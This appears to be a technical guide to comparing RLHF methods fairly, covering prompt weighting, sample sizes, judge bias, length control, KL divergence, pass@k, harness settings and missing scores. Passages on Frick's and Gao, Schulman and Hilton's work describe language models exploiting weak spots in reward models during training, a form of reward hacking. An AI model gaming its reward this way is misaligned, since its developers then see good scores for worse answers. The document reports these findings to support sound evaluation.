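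The order of the models may still be accurate. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between using a subset of a benchmark to predict scores on the full benchmark and using it to predict only the ranking, which is easier. Li and colleagues applied their procedure to WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and compared 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones. The ranking on the selected prompts had a correlation of 0.92 with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, compared with 0.46 for the random prompts. Selected prompts can therefore be better for cheaply ranking models of very different quality. They are riskier for comparing two tuned versions of one model, which may differ mainly in small talk or other requests that the selection removes.

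### Setting the weights

In this invented example, a judge compares the answers of models A and B directly on three slices.

| Slice | Share of users' prompts | Cost of a bad answer | A's win rate against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80% | 1 | 56% |
| Coding | 15% | 2 | 50% |
| Medical | 5% | 20 | 35% |

Weighting slices by frequency gives A an overall win rate of 54%. This is the natural choice for estimating which model users will prefer more often, but it gives rare slices little influence. If A lost every medical comparison, its overall win rate would fall by less than 2 points.

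If every slice has equal weight, A's win rate is 47%. Equal weights make sense when nobody knows how often each kind of prompt will occur, or when the aim is to find a model without serious weaknesses. But the result depends on how the evaluator divides the prompts into slices. Splitting chat into small talk and advice, with A winning 56% of each, would raise A's overall win rate to 49% without any change in the answers. Dehghani and colleagues found a similar problem in VTAB, a computer-vision benchmark, where two of the 19 tasks use the same images, which gives those images extra weight.

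Weighting by importance multiplies each slice's frequency by the harm a bad answer would do. The products are 0.8, 0.3 and 1.0, which give weights of 38%, 14% and 48% and an overall win rate for A of 45%. This suits a developer who considers one dangerous medical answer worse than many dull chats. The harm ratings are judgments, though, and someone who favors B could raise the medical rating until B wins, so people who have not seen the results should set the ratings. For some risks a minimum standard is better than a weight, because no improvement in chat makes up for dangerous medical advice.

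Language models can also be ranked by their scores on their weakest slices. In the experiment with nine reward models, Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories predicted the tuned model's success with users better than the reward model's average accuracy did. They suggest that a language model can exploit any weak area of the reward model during training. This is only weak evidence for ranking language models this way, because the sample is small and the finding concerns reward models.

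A slice's weight can be set separately from its number of prompts. If slice k has weight wₖ and nₖ prompts, each prompt gets weight wₖ/nₖ. The standard error of the overall win rate is then √(Σ wₖ²sₖ²/nₖ), where sₖ is the standard deviation of the results within the slice. For a fixed total number of prompts, this is smallest when nₖ is proportional to wₖsₖ. When win rates are near 50%, sₖ is about 0.5 on every slice, so the best nₖ is roughly proportional to wₖ.

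In the example, 1,000 prompts drawn by frequency include only 50 medical ones. With importance weights, the overall win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Keeping the same total but drawing 381 chat, 143 coding and 476 medical prompts reduces the standard error to 1.6 points.

### How many prompts are enough

Before collecting prompts, the evaluator should decide how small a gap the test needs to detect. Miller's sample-size formula can be written as

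n = (z₁ + z₂)² × s² / δ²

Here n is the number of independent prompts, δ is the gap to detect and s² is the variance of the results across prompts. The value z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value z₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a gap of size δ if it exists, and is 0.84 for 80%.

In a direct comparison of A and B without ties, equally good models each win half the time, so δ is the distance of A's win rate from 50%. Near 50%, s² is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Solving for δ gives about 1.4/√n.

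| Prompts | Smallest detectable distance from 50% | Win rate of the better model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22 points | 72% |
| 200 | 10 points | 60% |
| 500 | 6 points | 56% |
| 2,000 | 3 points | 53% |
| 5,000 | 2 points | 52% |

A test of 200 prompts can therefore detect a clear overall preference, but if the evaluator divides it into five slices of 40, a model would have to win about 72% of a slice for the test to reliably detect a preference there. FLASK's hardest slice has 89 prompts, enough to detect a distance of about 15 points in a direct comparison. An evaluator who plans claims about single slices should apply the formula to the smallest one.

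When models are scored separately on shared prompts, s² is the variance of the paired differences. In Miller's example, detecting a gap of 3 points with a variance of 1/9 requires 969 questions. Having each model answer every question several times also helps, because it averages out the randomness in the answers. In another of his examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further answers help less and less, because they cannot remove the variation between questions.

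### How far the mix of prompts moves rankings

*The Benchmark Lottery* was an early attempt to measure how much rankings depend on the choice of tests. Dehghani and colleagues ranked more than 55 models on every set of four tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners, and almost 60 of them differed in the order of the top three. Many of the models were variants of one architecture, so some scores were probably very close, and the counts do not show how many of the changes were due to chance.

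*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* found similar changes among 15 more recent open models. Of the 105 pairs of models, 29.5% changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. The researchers also drew 100 sets of 1,000 questions under each of four designs: random, balanced by subject, and matched to the subject mix of MixEval or of Chatbot Arena. They then compared each model's typical rank between each pair of designs. In English, 53.3% of these comparisons showed a significant difference. A significant difference need not be a reversal, because with 100 repetitions a test can detect quite small shifts in a model's average rank.

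Zheng and Yang provide the best-controlled evidence, because they compared a deliberate change in the questions with random changes of the same size. They took five benchmarks with checkable answers and kept the half of each one's questions that least favored any model family, such as Llama or Qwen, after allowing for the models' general ability. They weighted these questions to preserve the original mix of topics and difficulty. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random halves with the same mix.

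The overall rankings hardly changed. Their Kendall correlations with the original rankings, which measure how many pairs of models are in the same order, were between 0.90 and 0.95. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* explains that even a value of 0.80 means that 90% of pairs agree. Close pairs were much less stable. Among models from different families within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% changed order on four of the benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% in a typical random half. On the fifth, WinoGrande, about a third changed order with both deliberate and random selection, so the deliberate change had no detectable effect beyond chance.

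Comparisons of RLHF methods often involve close pairs, because the methods start from the same model. Zheng and Yang also examined close pairs from the same family that were tuned by different developers. On the four affected benchmarks, these pairs changed order about 10 percentage points more often than in random halves. The effect was smaller than for pairs from different families, but large enough that a lead of under one point is weak evidence of which method is better on a slightly different mix of prompts.

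### Recording the choices before scoring

Since the prompt mix can decide a close ranking, an evaluator who chooses it after seeing the scores can often make a preferred method win, even unintentionally. Dehghani and colleagues warn that researchers in fields without agreed tests can fit benchmarks to their models. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) re-ranked the methods in an earlier benchmark study under many combinations of reasonable choices. The choice of datasets and performance measure accounted for much of the variation in the rankings, which varied more with fewer datasets.

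A short dated file is enough to prevent this. It should contain:

- the target distribution, the source of the prompts and the rules for excluding any
- the prompt identifiers, with the slice and weight of each prompt
- the main score, the treatment of ties and the smallest gap that would matter
- the slices about which the evaluator plans to make separate claims

The evaluator can explore other slices afterwards, as long as they label the results as exploratory. Zheng and Yang fixed their one-point definition of a close pair in advance and presented results for other thresholds as descriptive. They labeled the comparison within families as a later addition, so readers know to treat it with more caution.

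## Keeping everything except the method the same

Isolating the effect of the method requires more than giving every model the same prompts. The models also need to be trained from the same starting model on the same data, with comparable tuning budgets and the same rule for picking a checkpoint. At test time they need suitable chat templates, comparable decoding settings and token limits, the same rule for extracting answers, the same number of attempts, and the same judge and opponent. A mismatch in any of these can have a larger effect than the difference between two good methods.

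### Starting model and training data

Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 newsletter post, describes a comparison of DPO and PPO on Llama 2 13B. It reports that DPO raised the average score by 1.3 points when trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and by 2.9 points when trained on UltraFeedback, a better dataset, and that switching to PPO on UltraFeedback added another 1.2 points. If PPO had the same 1.2-point advantage on the Anthropic data, a developer who compared PPO trained on that data with DPO trained on UltraFeedback would find DPO ahead, even though PPO was better on both datasets.

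The same researchers had less success with PPO when they moved from Llama 2 to other base models. Every method in a comparison should therefore start from the same SFT checkpoint. Repeating the comparison with a second base model shows whether the ranking stays the same.

DPO uses preference pairs directly, while PPO uses them only through its reward model. A fair comparison therefore trains PPO's reward model on the same pairs that DPO gets. If the reward model was trained on ten times as many pairs, the result partly reflects the extra data.

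### Tuning budget and checkpoints

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems using six methods of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. On 821 test problems, GRPO had an average accuracy of 25.1% at training step 150. RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers, had 28.1%. By step 450, GRPO had reached 28.3%, so comparing that later checkpoint with the RLOO one would rank GRPO first.

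Equal numbers of steps do not guarantee equal budgets either. DAPO, which uses the dynamic sampling described earlier, had the highest accuracy on the training problems, 31.4%, but needed roughly three to six times as many samples per batch as the other methods. Counting the budget in steps therefore favors DAPO, which would get far fewer steps if every method generated the same number of answers. The evaluator should state which budget was equal and preferably report scores at several budgets.

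The rule for picking checkpoints can also decide a close ranking. If method A peaks early and then gets worse while method B improves slowly, taking the last checkpoint favors B, and taking the best one may favor A. Either rule is acceptable if it is applied to every method with the same number of candidate checkpoints, and if the prompts used to select checkpoints are separate from those used to rank the methods.

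### An equal search over seventeen methods

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tried to equalize all of this on a large scale. They count seventeen methods, although their table of win rates has eighteen rows. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each task, every method started from the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, already trained for that task. The reward came from a 2-billion-parameter reward model or, for summaries only, from a formula that combined a length penalty with ROUGE, a measure of overlap with a reference summary.

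After consulting the methods' inventors, the researchers chose a grid of settings for each method. Each grid had three learning rates (which control the size of each update), three weights for the KL penalty and, normally, three values of one setting specific to the method. A full grid has 27 combinations, and the whole project took over 3,500 training runs. The researchers used ROUGE and reward to pick the best runs, then used a larger Gemma model, with 7 billion parameters, to judge each method's answers against the SFT model's on 200 prompts.

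The table shows five of the methods. REINFORCE is an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. It subtracts a baseline, which is an expected reward, from the actual reward. IPO is a variant of DPO.

| Method | Summaries, 2B judge | Summaries, 7B judge | Helpfulness and harmlessness, 2B judge | Helpfulness and harmlessness, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65% | 75% | 63% | 68% |
| DPO | 62% | 69% | 67% | 69% |
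| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 69% | 64% | 69% |
| IPO | 66% | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| PPO | 54% | 58% | 57% | 59% |

The leader on summaries depends on the judge. With the smaller judge, IPO and REINFORCE with baseline score one point above GRPO, but with the larger judge they score six points below it. With 200 prompts, each score has a standard error of over 3 points, so neither lead is reliable. PPO scores 17 points below GRPO on summaries with the larger judge, a gap too large to attribute to prompt sampling. Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the consistently top-performing methods, but on the second task it did about as well as the SFT model.

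An equal grid may still suit some methods better than others. The best runs tended to use the smallest learning rates, and PPO's best rate was the lowest on the grid in two of the three combinations of task and reward, so an even lower rate might have helped it. The DPO in this study also differs from the original version because it collects new preferences during training instead of using a fixed set of pairs. The ranking is therefore good evidence of what these versions achieve with this search on a small model, but weaker evidence of what an expert could get from PPO.

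### What an unreliable judge costs

Spangher and colleagues estimate that their judge is right 70% of the time. Suppose its errors are symmetric, meaning that it picks the worse answer 30% of the time whichever model wrote it. A true win rate of p then appears as

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

With a judge that is right 70% of the time, a true win rate of 60% appears as 54%, so the lead over 50% shrinks from 10 points to 4. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the lead. By the sample-size formula used earlier, with 80% power, the evaluator needs about 1,200 prompts instead of about 200. In general, if the judge's accuracy is a, the number of prompts needed is multiplied by 1/(2a − 1)².

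| Judge's accuracy | How a true 60% win rate appears | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 200 |
| 90% | 58% | 310 |
| 80% | 56% | 540 |
| 70% | 54% | 1,200 |
| 60% | 52% | 4,900 |

The 200 prompts in the study were enough to detect an apparent win rate of 60%. With this judge, that corresponds to a true win rate of 75%, so the test could easily miss smaller improvements over the SFT model.

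Reversing the formula to "correct" a published win rate is risky. If a judge is 70% accurate and its errors are symmetric, no model's expected measured win rate can exceed 70%, yet GRPO has 75% on summaries. This is only about 1.5 standard errors above the limit, so it may be luck. The judge may also be more accurate when one answer is much better, or its errors may favor the style of the tuned models.

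Symmetric judging errors shrink every lead but preserve the expected order of the models, while errors that favor one model can reverse it. For example, a judge might be right 80% of the time when the longer answer is better and 60% of the time when the shorter one is, which averages 70% if the two cases are equally common. If models A and B are equally good but A always writes more, A wins 80% of the comparisons in which its answer is better and 40% of those in which it is worse, for an apparent win rate of 60%. Adding more prompts won't bring that rate back to 50%. Evaluators can detect this bias by having people judge a sample of the pairs, then computing the judge's accuracy separately for pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one.

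### Length control

A preference for long answers is a problem in RLHF comparisons because tuning often makes answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this preference by asking the same version of GPT-4 for concise or detailed answers. Its win rate ranged from about 23% to 64%.

Their remedy is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice on each prompt:

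log odds that the judge prefers the model = quality + prompt difficulty + length effect

The quality term measures how good the model is relative to the opponent. The difficulty term allows for models that do relatively better or worse on hard prompts. The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the opponent's. The length-controlled win rate is the fitted regression's average predicted win probability over all the prompts, with the length term set to zero. With this correction, the scores of the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 ranged only from about 42% to 52%, and AlpacaEval's ranking agreed better with Chatbot Arena's.

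The correction estimates how the judge would choose if the answers had the same length. It doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may unfairly lower the score of a model whose answers are longer because they are more complete. A high score also doesn't show that a model is concise. Interconnects reports that the PPO models from its comparison scored well on the length-controlled measure but were still "extremely yappy". An evaluator should publish the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average answer length together. If the two win rates produce different rankings, as they did for the Gemma and SimPO models that Meng and colleagues compared, the order depends on how much credit a longer answer should get.

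### How far each method has moved the model

Methods also differ in how far they move a model from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a prompt x is

KL = average of [log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)] over answers y written by the tuned model

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the tuned model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model does. To estimate the KL divergence, an evaluator samples answers from the tuned model, computes their log probabilities under both models and averages the differences over many prompts. The result is zero if the models are identical. With natural logarithms, a value of 10 means the tuned model's answers are typically about 22,000 times as likely under that model as under the starting one.

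Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how quality changes with this distance. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As they tuned language models against a smaller reward model, its score tended to keep rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This decline is called overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, the gold score approximately followed

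R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). Training beyond that point makes the answers worse by the gold standard, even if the training reward still looks good.

Two methods can therefore change places depending on how far each has gone. The win rates below are invented.

| KL divergence from the SFT model | Method A | Method B |
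|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 54% |
| 10 | 62% | 59% |
| 20 | 60% | 64% |
| 40 | 52% | 61% |

An evaluator who tests one checkpoint of each method will rank A first at a KL divergence of 10 and B first at 20. B also has the higher peak. Giving both methods the same penalty weight does not solve the problem, because the same weight can lead to different KL divergences. It is better to train each method with several penalty weights, or to save several checkpoints, and plot the win rate against the KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and PPO this way on film reviews, with a classifier supplying the true reward, and DPO had the higher reward at every KL divergence.

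Whether to compare methods at equal distance from the starting model depends on the developer's goal. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n selection did for a similar gain. Best-of-n selection samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. A developer who only wants the best answers can compare the methods' peaks, provided they find those peaks using separate prompts. The whole curve matters more to a developer who also wants to preserve the starting model's other abilities.

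### Templates, decoding and answer extraction

A chat template is the set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Models tuned from the same SFT checkpoint normally share a template. When models come from different developers, each should be given the template it was trained with, because an unfamiliar one can lower its score for reasons unrelated to the tuning method.

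Worked examples in the prompt raise a similar problem. Evaluators often add them for base models, which may otherwise give badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Yue and colleagues left them out so that base and tuned models got the same prompts. Leaving them out probably makes the gain from tuning look larger when each model gets one attempt, because tuning also teaches the expected format.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. Yue and colleagues found that the base model's performance dropped at temperatures above 1.0, while the tuned model's stayed fairly stable. They tested at 0.6, which suited both models. Testing at a high temperature would have made the gain from tuning look larger than it is at ordinary settings.

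A limit on answer length can reverse a ranking in the same way. Suppose A solves 70% of problems with no limit and B solves 66%, but a limit cuts off 8% of A's correct solutions and none of B's. A's score then falls to 64.4%, below B's. The program that extracts answers can have the same effect if it accepts only a number in a box and A often writes the right number elsewhere. Li (2026), a published case discussed later, distinguishes strict from flexible extraction for this reason. Reporting how many responses hit the limit and how many had no extractable answer makes both problems easy to spot.

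### One attempt or many

Most rankings use the average score of a single answer. An alternative for checkable answers is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it writes n answers to a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the probability that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong.

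Changing the number of attempts per problem can reverse a ranking, because extra attempts help some models more than others. Suppose model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B has a 20% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt, A leads by 50% to 20%. With ten, A still solves 50%, but B solves 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they compared tuned models with their base models on the 821 test problems.

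| Model | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% |
| GRPO, step 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Tuning nearly tripled accuracy at one attempt, but the advantage had vanished at 256 attempts. Longer training with GRPO kept raising accuracy at one attempt while lowering it at 256, until the tuned model was 5.2 points behind the base model at 256 attempts. That deficit is more than twice its standard error, even if one treats the two scores as separate samples. On another test, called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its tuned version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

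The researchers conclude that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find occasionally, and that it narrows the range of problems the model can solve. They state in the abstract that base models score higher when k is large, but their comparison of six methods supports this less clearly. At 256 attempts, three of the six scored slightly higher than the base model on the 821 problems, and all six did on MATH500, an easier set where every score was above 96%. The differences there are too small to establish a ranking.

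A model given 256 attempts may reach a right answer by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. Of 25 very hard school-mathematics problems that the base model solved at least once, 24 had at least one valid chain of reasoning. For the tuned model, it was 23 of 25. The researchers also raised the tuned model's temperature until its answers were about as varied as the base model's. This slightly improved its results when it had many attempts, but the base model stayed ahead.

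The right number of attempts depends on how people will use the model. Someone asking a chatbot a question usually reads one answer. A coding system can generate a hundred programs and keep one that passes the tests, so its developer may care more about pass@100. A high pass@k is of little practical use without a way to recognize a correct answer.

### Identical settings or the best settings for each model

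Evaluators disagree about whether they should test every model with identical settings or with the settings that suit it best. A 2026 dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out, shows how much this choice can matter. The dispute concerns finished commercial models, so it gives no evidence about which tuning method is better.

The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests models on games. It connects each model to the games through a harness, a program that passes information between them and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness had put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded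 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result. In its Standard harness, every model has the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Those two runs also used different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is similar or larger at matching levels:

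| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the differences of one or two points within the adapter column may be noise. The differences between the columns are at least 35.9 points.

Comparisons of scores from different test conditions can be badly wrong. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Those figures cannot show which model is better, because Sol's score came from OpenAI's own harness on the public games, while Opus 5's came from ARC Prize's test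 on non-public games.

The argument for identical settings is that every developer's model takes the same test. ARC Prize also thinks that a generally intelligent system should manage with a minimal interface. OpenAI argues for using each developer's settings because customers use the models that way, and because a generic harness can lack something a model was trained to rely on. Even settings that are nominally the same can affect models unequally. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether the interface used for OpenAI's models lacked features that Anthropic's already offered.

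François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that different settings could create "a potential parity issue", which he considered acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

Identical settings are the better default for comparing tuning methods, because the methods can share their supporting software, which makes the remaining difference easier to attribute to tuning. A test with each developer's settings measures the model and its software together, which usually matters more to someone choosing a product. If one method needs a different temperature or answer limit to work well, the evaluator can let every method try the same number of settings on prompts outside the test, fix the best setting for each method before the test, and also publish the scores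 under common settings.

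## What to do when scores are missing or models answered different prompts

When a score is missing, the evaluator should find out why before correcting for it statistically. If the test system failed, the evaluator should rerun the prompt. If the model failed, the failure should count in its score. Statistical corrections are for scores that nobody can obtain, and each one depends on an assumption about the missing answers that the evaluator cannot confirm from the other scores.

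### Why scores go missing

Server crashes, dropped connections and judge outages are failures of the test system. The evaluator should rerun those prompts under a rule fixed beforehand, such as up to three tries after an error message. The rule should apply to every model and exclude wrong answers, because retrying those would raise the score. Some crashes are harder to classify. If a model writes such long answers that the server runs out of memory, and users will have the same kind of server, the crash should count against the model.

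Token limits, which cap the length of an answer, need a similar judgment. If the finished product will have the same limit, an unfinished answer is a failure. If the evaluator chose the limit only to save money, raising it for all models and regenerating the unfinished answers is better.

Refusing a harmless request is a failure, but a refusal is usually the right response to a harmful one. For a win rate, the judge can compare a refusal with the opponent's answer just as it compares any other pair of answers. Dropping refusals would reward a model for refusing questions it would have got wrong.

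Sometimes the extraction program finds no answer in a model's output. If the product needs a fixed format, for instance because other software reads the output, the missing answer counts as a failure of the model. If the format doesn't matter and a person can see the right answer, the evaluator should fix the program and rerun it on every model's saved outputs.

Other scores are missing because nobody ran the test. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) lists several causes, including benchmarks that are too large or expensive to run, private data, and tasks that need specialist knowledge. An evaluator who can afford only 200 of 1,000 prompts for an expensive model should draw them at random rather than pick the shortest, which would cost less but may also be easier.

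### An example with 100 prompts

Models A and B take a test of 100 prompts with checkable answers. A answers all of them and gets 70 right. B runs out of tokens on 20 hard prompts and gets 62 of the other 80 right.

| Model | 80 prompts that both finished | 20 prompts that B did not finish | All 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 right (75%) | 10 right | 70% |
| B | 62 right (77.5%) | unknown | 62% if unfinished answers count as wrong |

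B leads on the shared 80 prompts, and A leads on all 100. If users will face the same token limit, A is the better choice, because B would give them a right answer only 62% of the time. If the limit existed only in the test, B's score without it is unknown, but it lies between 62% (if B got none of the other 20 prompts right) and 82% (if it got all of them right).

If scores run from 0 to 1, a share m of a model's scores is missing, and the rest average s, then the model's average over all prompts lies between (1 − m)s and (1 − m)s + m, whatever the missing scores would have been. The width of this range is m. When both models have missing scores, the range for the gap between their averages is as wide as their two missing shares added together.

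Bounds on a model's full score are sometimes enough to rank it. If B had run out of tokens on only five prompts and got 62 of the other 95 right, its full score could not exceed 67%, so A would rank first regardless of the missing answers. With 20 missing, A's 70% falls inside B's range. B would need to get 9 of the 20 right to pass A, which got 10 of them right. The evaluator could find out whether B does by running it on them again with a higher token limit, which would be more convincing than any of the repairs below.

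### Dropping prompts or reweighting slices

The simplest fix is to score all models only on the prompts that all of them finished. This gives the right gap for the full test if the gap on the dropped prompts would have been the same. In the example, this assumes that B would also have led by 2.5 points on the 20 hard prompts. That may be wrong, because B probably ran out of tokens on many of them while failing to find a solution.

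The common subset also shrinks as models are added. If ten models each miss a different random 5% of the prompts, only about 60% of the prompts remain. A model with many missing scores can also change the order of two models that answered everything. Suppose model D answers all 100 prompts and gets 66 right, including 62 of the 80 that B finished. On all 100 prompts, D ranks below A, 66 to 70. If the evaluator adds B and drops the 20 prompts B didn't finish, D ranks above A, 62 to 60.

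Reweighting the slices to a common mix, as in the earlier example of chat and reasoning prompts, keeps more of the data. Suppose the test had 60 easy and 40 hard prompts, and B finished all the easy ones and half the hard ones.

| Model | Easy prompts | Hard prompts that B finished | Hard prompts that B did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 60 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| B | 51 of 60 | 11 of 20 | unknown |

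B's scores are 85% on easy prompts and 55% on the hard prompts it finished. With weights of 60% and 40%, its overall score is 73%, against A's 70%. This assumes that B would have got 55% of the unfinished hard prompts right. A did equally well on the hard prompts B finished and the ones it didn't, which offers some support for the assumption. But prompts of equal difficulty for A may not be equally difficult for B, and B running out of tokens suggests that the unfinished prompts were harder for it.

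Scores are "missing not at random" when the chance that a score is missing depends on the score itself, even after accounting for known properties such as the slice. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* warns that ignoring incomplete samples can bias an evaluation, especially in this case. The paper is about missing answer keys, but missing answers cause the same problem. It proposes multiple imputation, which means filling each gap with a plausible value, computing the score, and repeating this many times to see how much the score varies.

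If the evaluator filled B's 20 gaps at random with a 55% chance of success each, B would finish ahead of A in about 87% of the repetitions. But if B's real chance on those prompts were 20%, it would almost always finish behind, so it is a good idea to repeat the calculation with several lower chances of success and report where the order changes.

Reweighting does not work when a model has no scores on a slice. If B answered no Korean prompts, its scores on other languages cannot show how well it handles Korean. The evaluator can either publish a ranking for the remaining languages or leave B out of the overall ranking.

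### Estimating how hard each prompt is

A mixed model is a regression that gives every language model and every prompt its own term. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, writes the score of model m on prompt i as

sᵢₘ = μ + αₘ + δᵢ + γᵢₘ

Here μ is the overall average, αₘ is how far model m is above or below it, δᵢ is how easy prompt i is for all the models, and γᵢₘ is what remains. If B did not answer a prompt but five other models did, their results show whether the prompt was easy. A model that answered mostly hard prompts therefore has its score adjusted upward.

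Mandujano Reyes applied this to six language models of about 7 billion parameters and 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. In a regression with a term for each subject but not for each question, the gap between two models had a standard error of 1.57 points. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 1.30 points. Subject terms alone cannot account for differences in difficulty between questions in the same subject. The experiment shows the gain in precision, but it doesn't test how well the method works when answers are missing, because all six models answered every question.

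With only two models, the method cannot fix the 100-prompt comparison. If each prompt's term is free to take any value, the 20 prompts that only A answered do not affect the gap, and B leads by the same 2.5 points as on the common subset. Mixed models normally treat the prompt terms as random draws from a shared distribution. B's estimated score is then 77.5 − 5r, where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. With r = 0.5, the estimate is 75%, and B's lead over A grows to 5 points. The lead grows because the regression attributes part of A's lower score on the 20 prompts to bad luck specific to A, so it reduces B's estimate by less than the full 5 points.

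The regression also assumes that B's advantage is the same on every prompt, apart from random variation. If B is good at chat and poor at mathematics, its chat results will inflate its estimated scores on the mathematics prompts it did not answer. Adding a separate term for each model on each slice can reduce this error where there are enough answers.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, uses a similar idea for right and wrong answers. Its common two-parameter version gives the chance that model m solves prompt i as

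P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ)))

where θₘ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the prompt's difficulty, and aᵢ, called discrimination, controls how sharply the prompt separates weaker from stronger models. Suppose every aᵢ is 1. A model that solves 73% of prompts with a difficulty of 0 has an ability of about 1, while one that solves 50% of prompts with a difficulty of 2 has an ability of 2. The second model ranks higher despite its lower percentage.

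Item response theory can compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests have enough prompts or models in common. But estimating the difficulty and discrimination of every prompt requires results from many models, which a comparison of three or four tuning methods rarely has. The formula also gives each model a single ability, so it can badly misjudge a coding specialist that answered only coding prompts. And if an evaluator leaves out the answers that B failed to finish, item response theory, like the other repairs, treats the missing scores as uninformative and tends to overestimate B.

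### Ranking within each task

Averaging the available scores can produce absurd results when whole tasks are missing, because one model's average may come from an easy task and another's from a hard one. Himmi and colleagues instead rank the models on each task by score, then combine the rankings.

For a task that some models skipped, their method considers every complete ranking that keeps the tested models in their observed order. Suppose A beat B on a task and C has no score, so C could come first, second or third. C is ahead of A in one of the three rankings and ahead of B in two, so it gets one third of a win over A and two thirds of a win over B. In general, a model without a score gets r/(k + 1) of a win over the model that placed r-th of the k tested. If neither model in a pair has a score, each gets half a win. The method adds these fractions over all tasks and ranks the models by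 their totals, which is a form of the Borda count, a voting rule that scores candidates by their positions.

One example uses ten anonymous models from XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, with 18 of the 40 scores removed. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Classification | Structured prediction | Question answering | Sentence retrieval | Place by average | Place by Himmi and colleagues' method |
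|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 90.3 | missing | 76.3 | 93.7 | 3 | 1 |
| M4 | 88.3 | missing | missing | missing | 2 | 7 |
| M5 | missing | missing | missing | missing | 10 | 6 |
| M7 | missing | missing | missing | 92.6 | 1 | 5 |

Averaging puts M7 first because its only score comes from the task where scores were highest, even though M0 beat it on that task. The rank-based method puts M0 first, which is more sensible, but it also puts M5, which took no tests, sixth, ahead of M4, which has a score. The method treats a missing score as a place in the middle of the ranking, so skipping a task helps a model that would have come last on it and hurts one that would have come first.

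Himmi and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks by removing scores at random and comparing the new ranking with the one from the complete scores. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was higher for their method than for averaging, typically by more than 0.1 when 5% to 40% of the scores were missing. They found the same advantage on a collection of over 131 million scores of individual answers, after removing all of a system's results on randomly chosen tasks.

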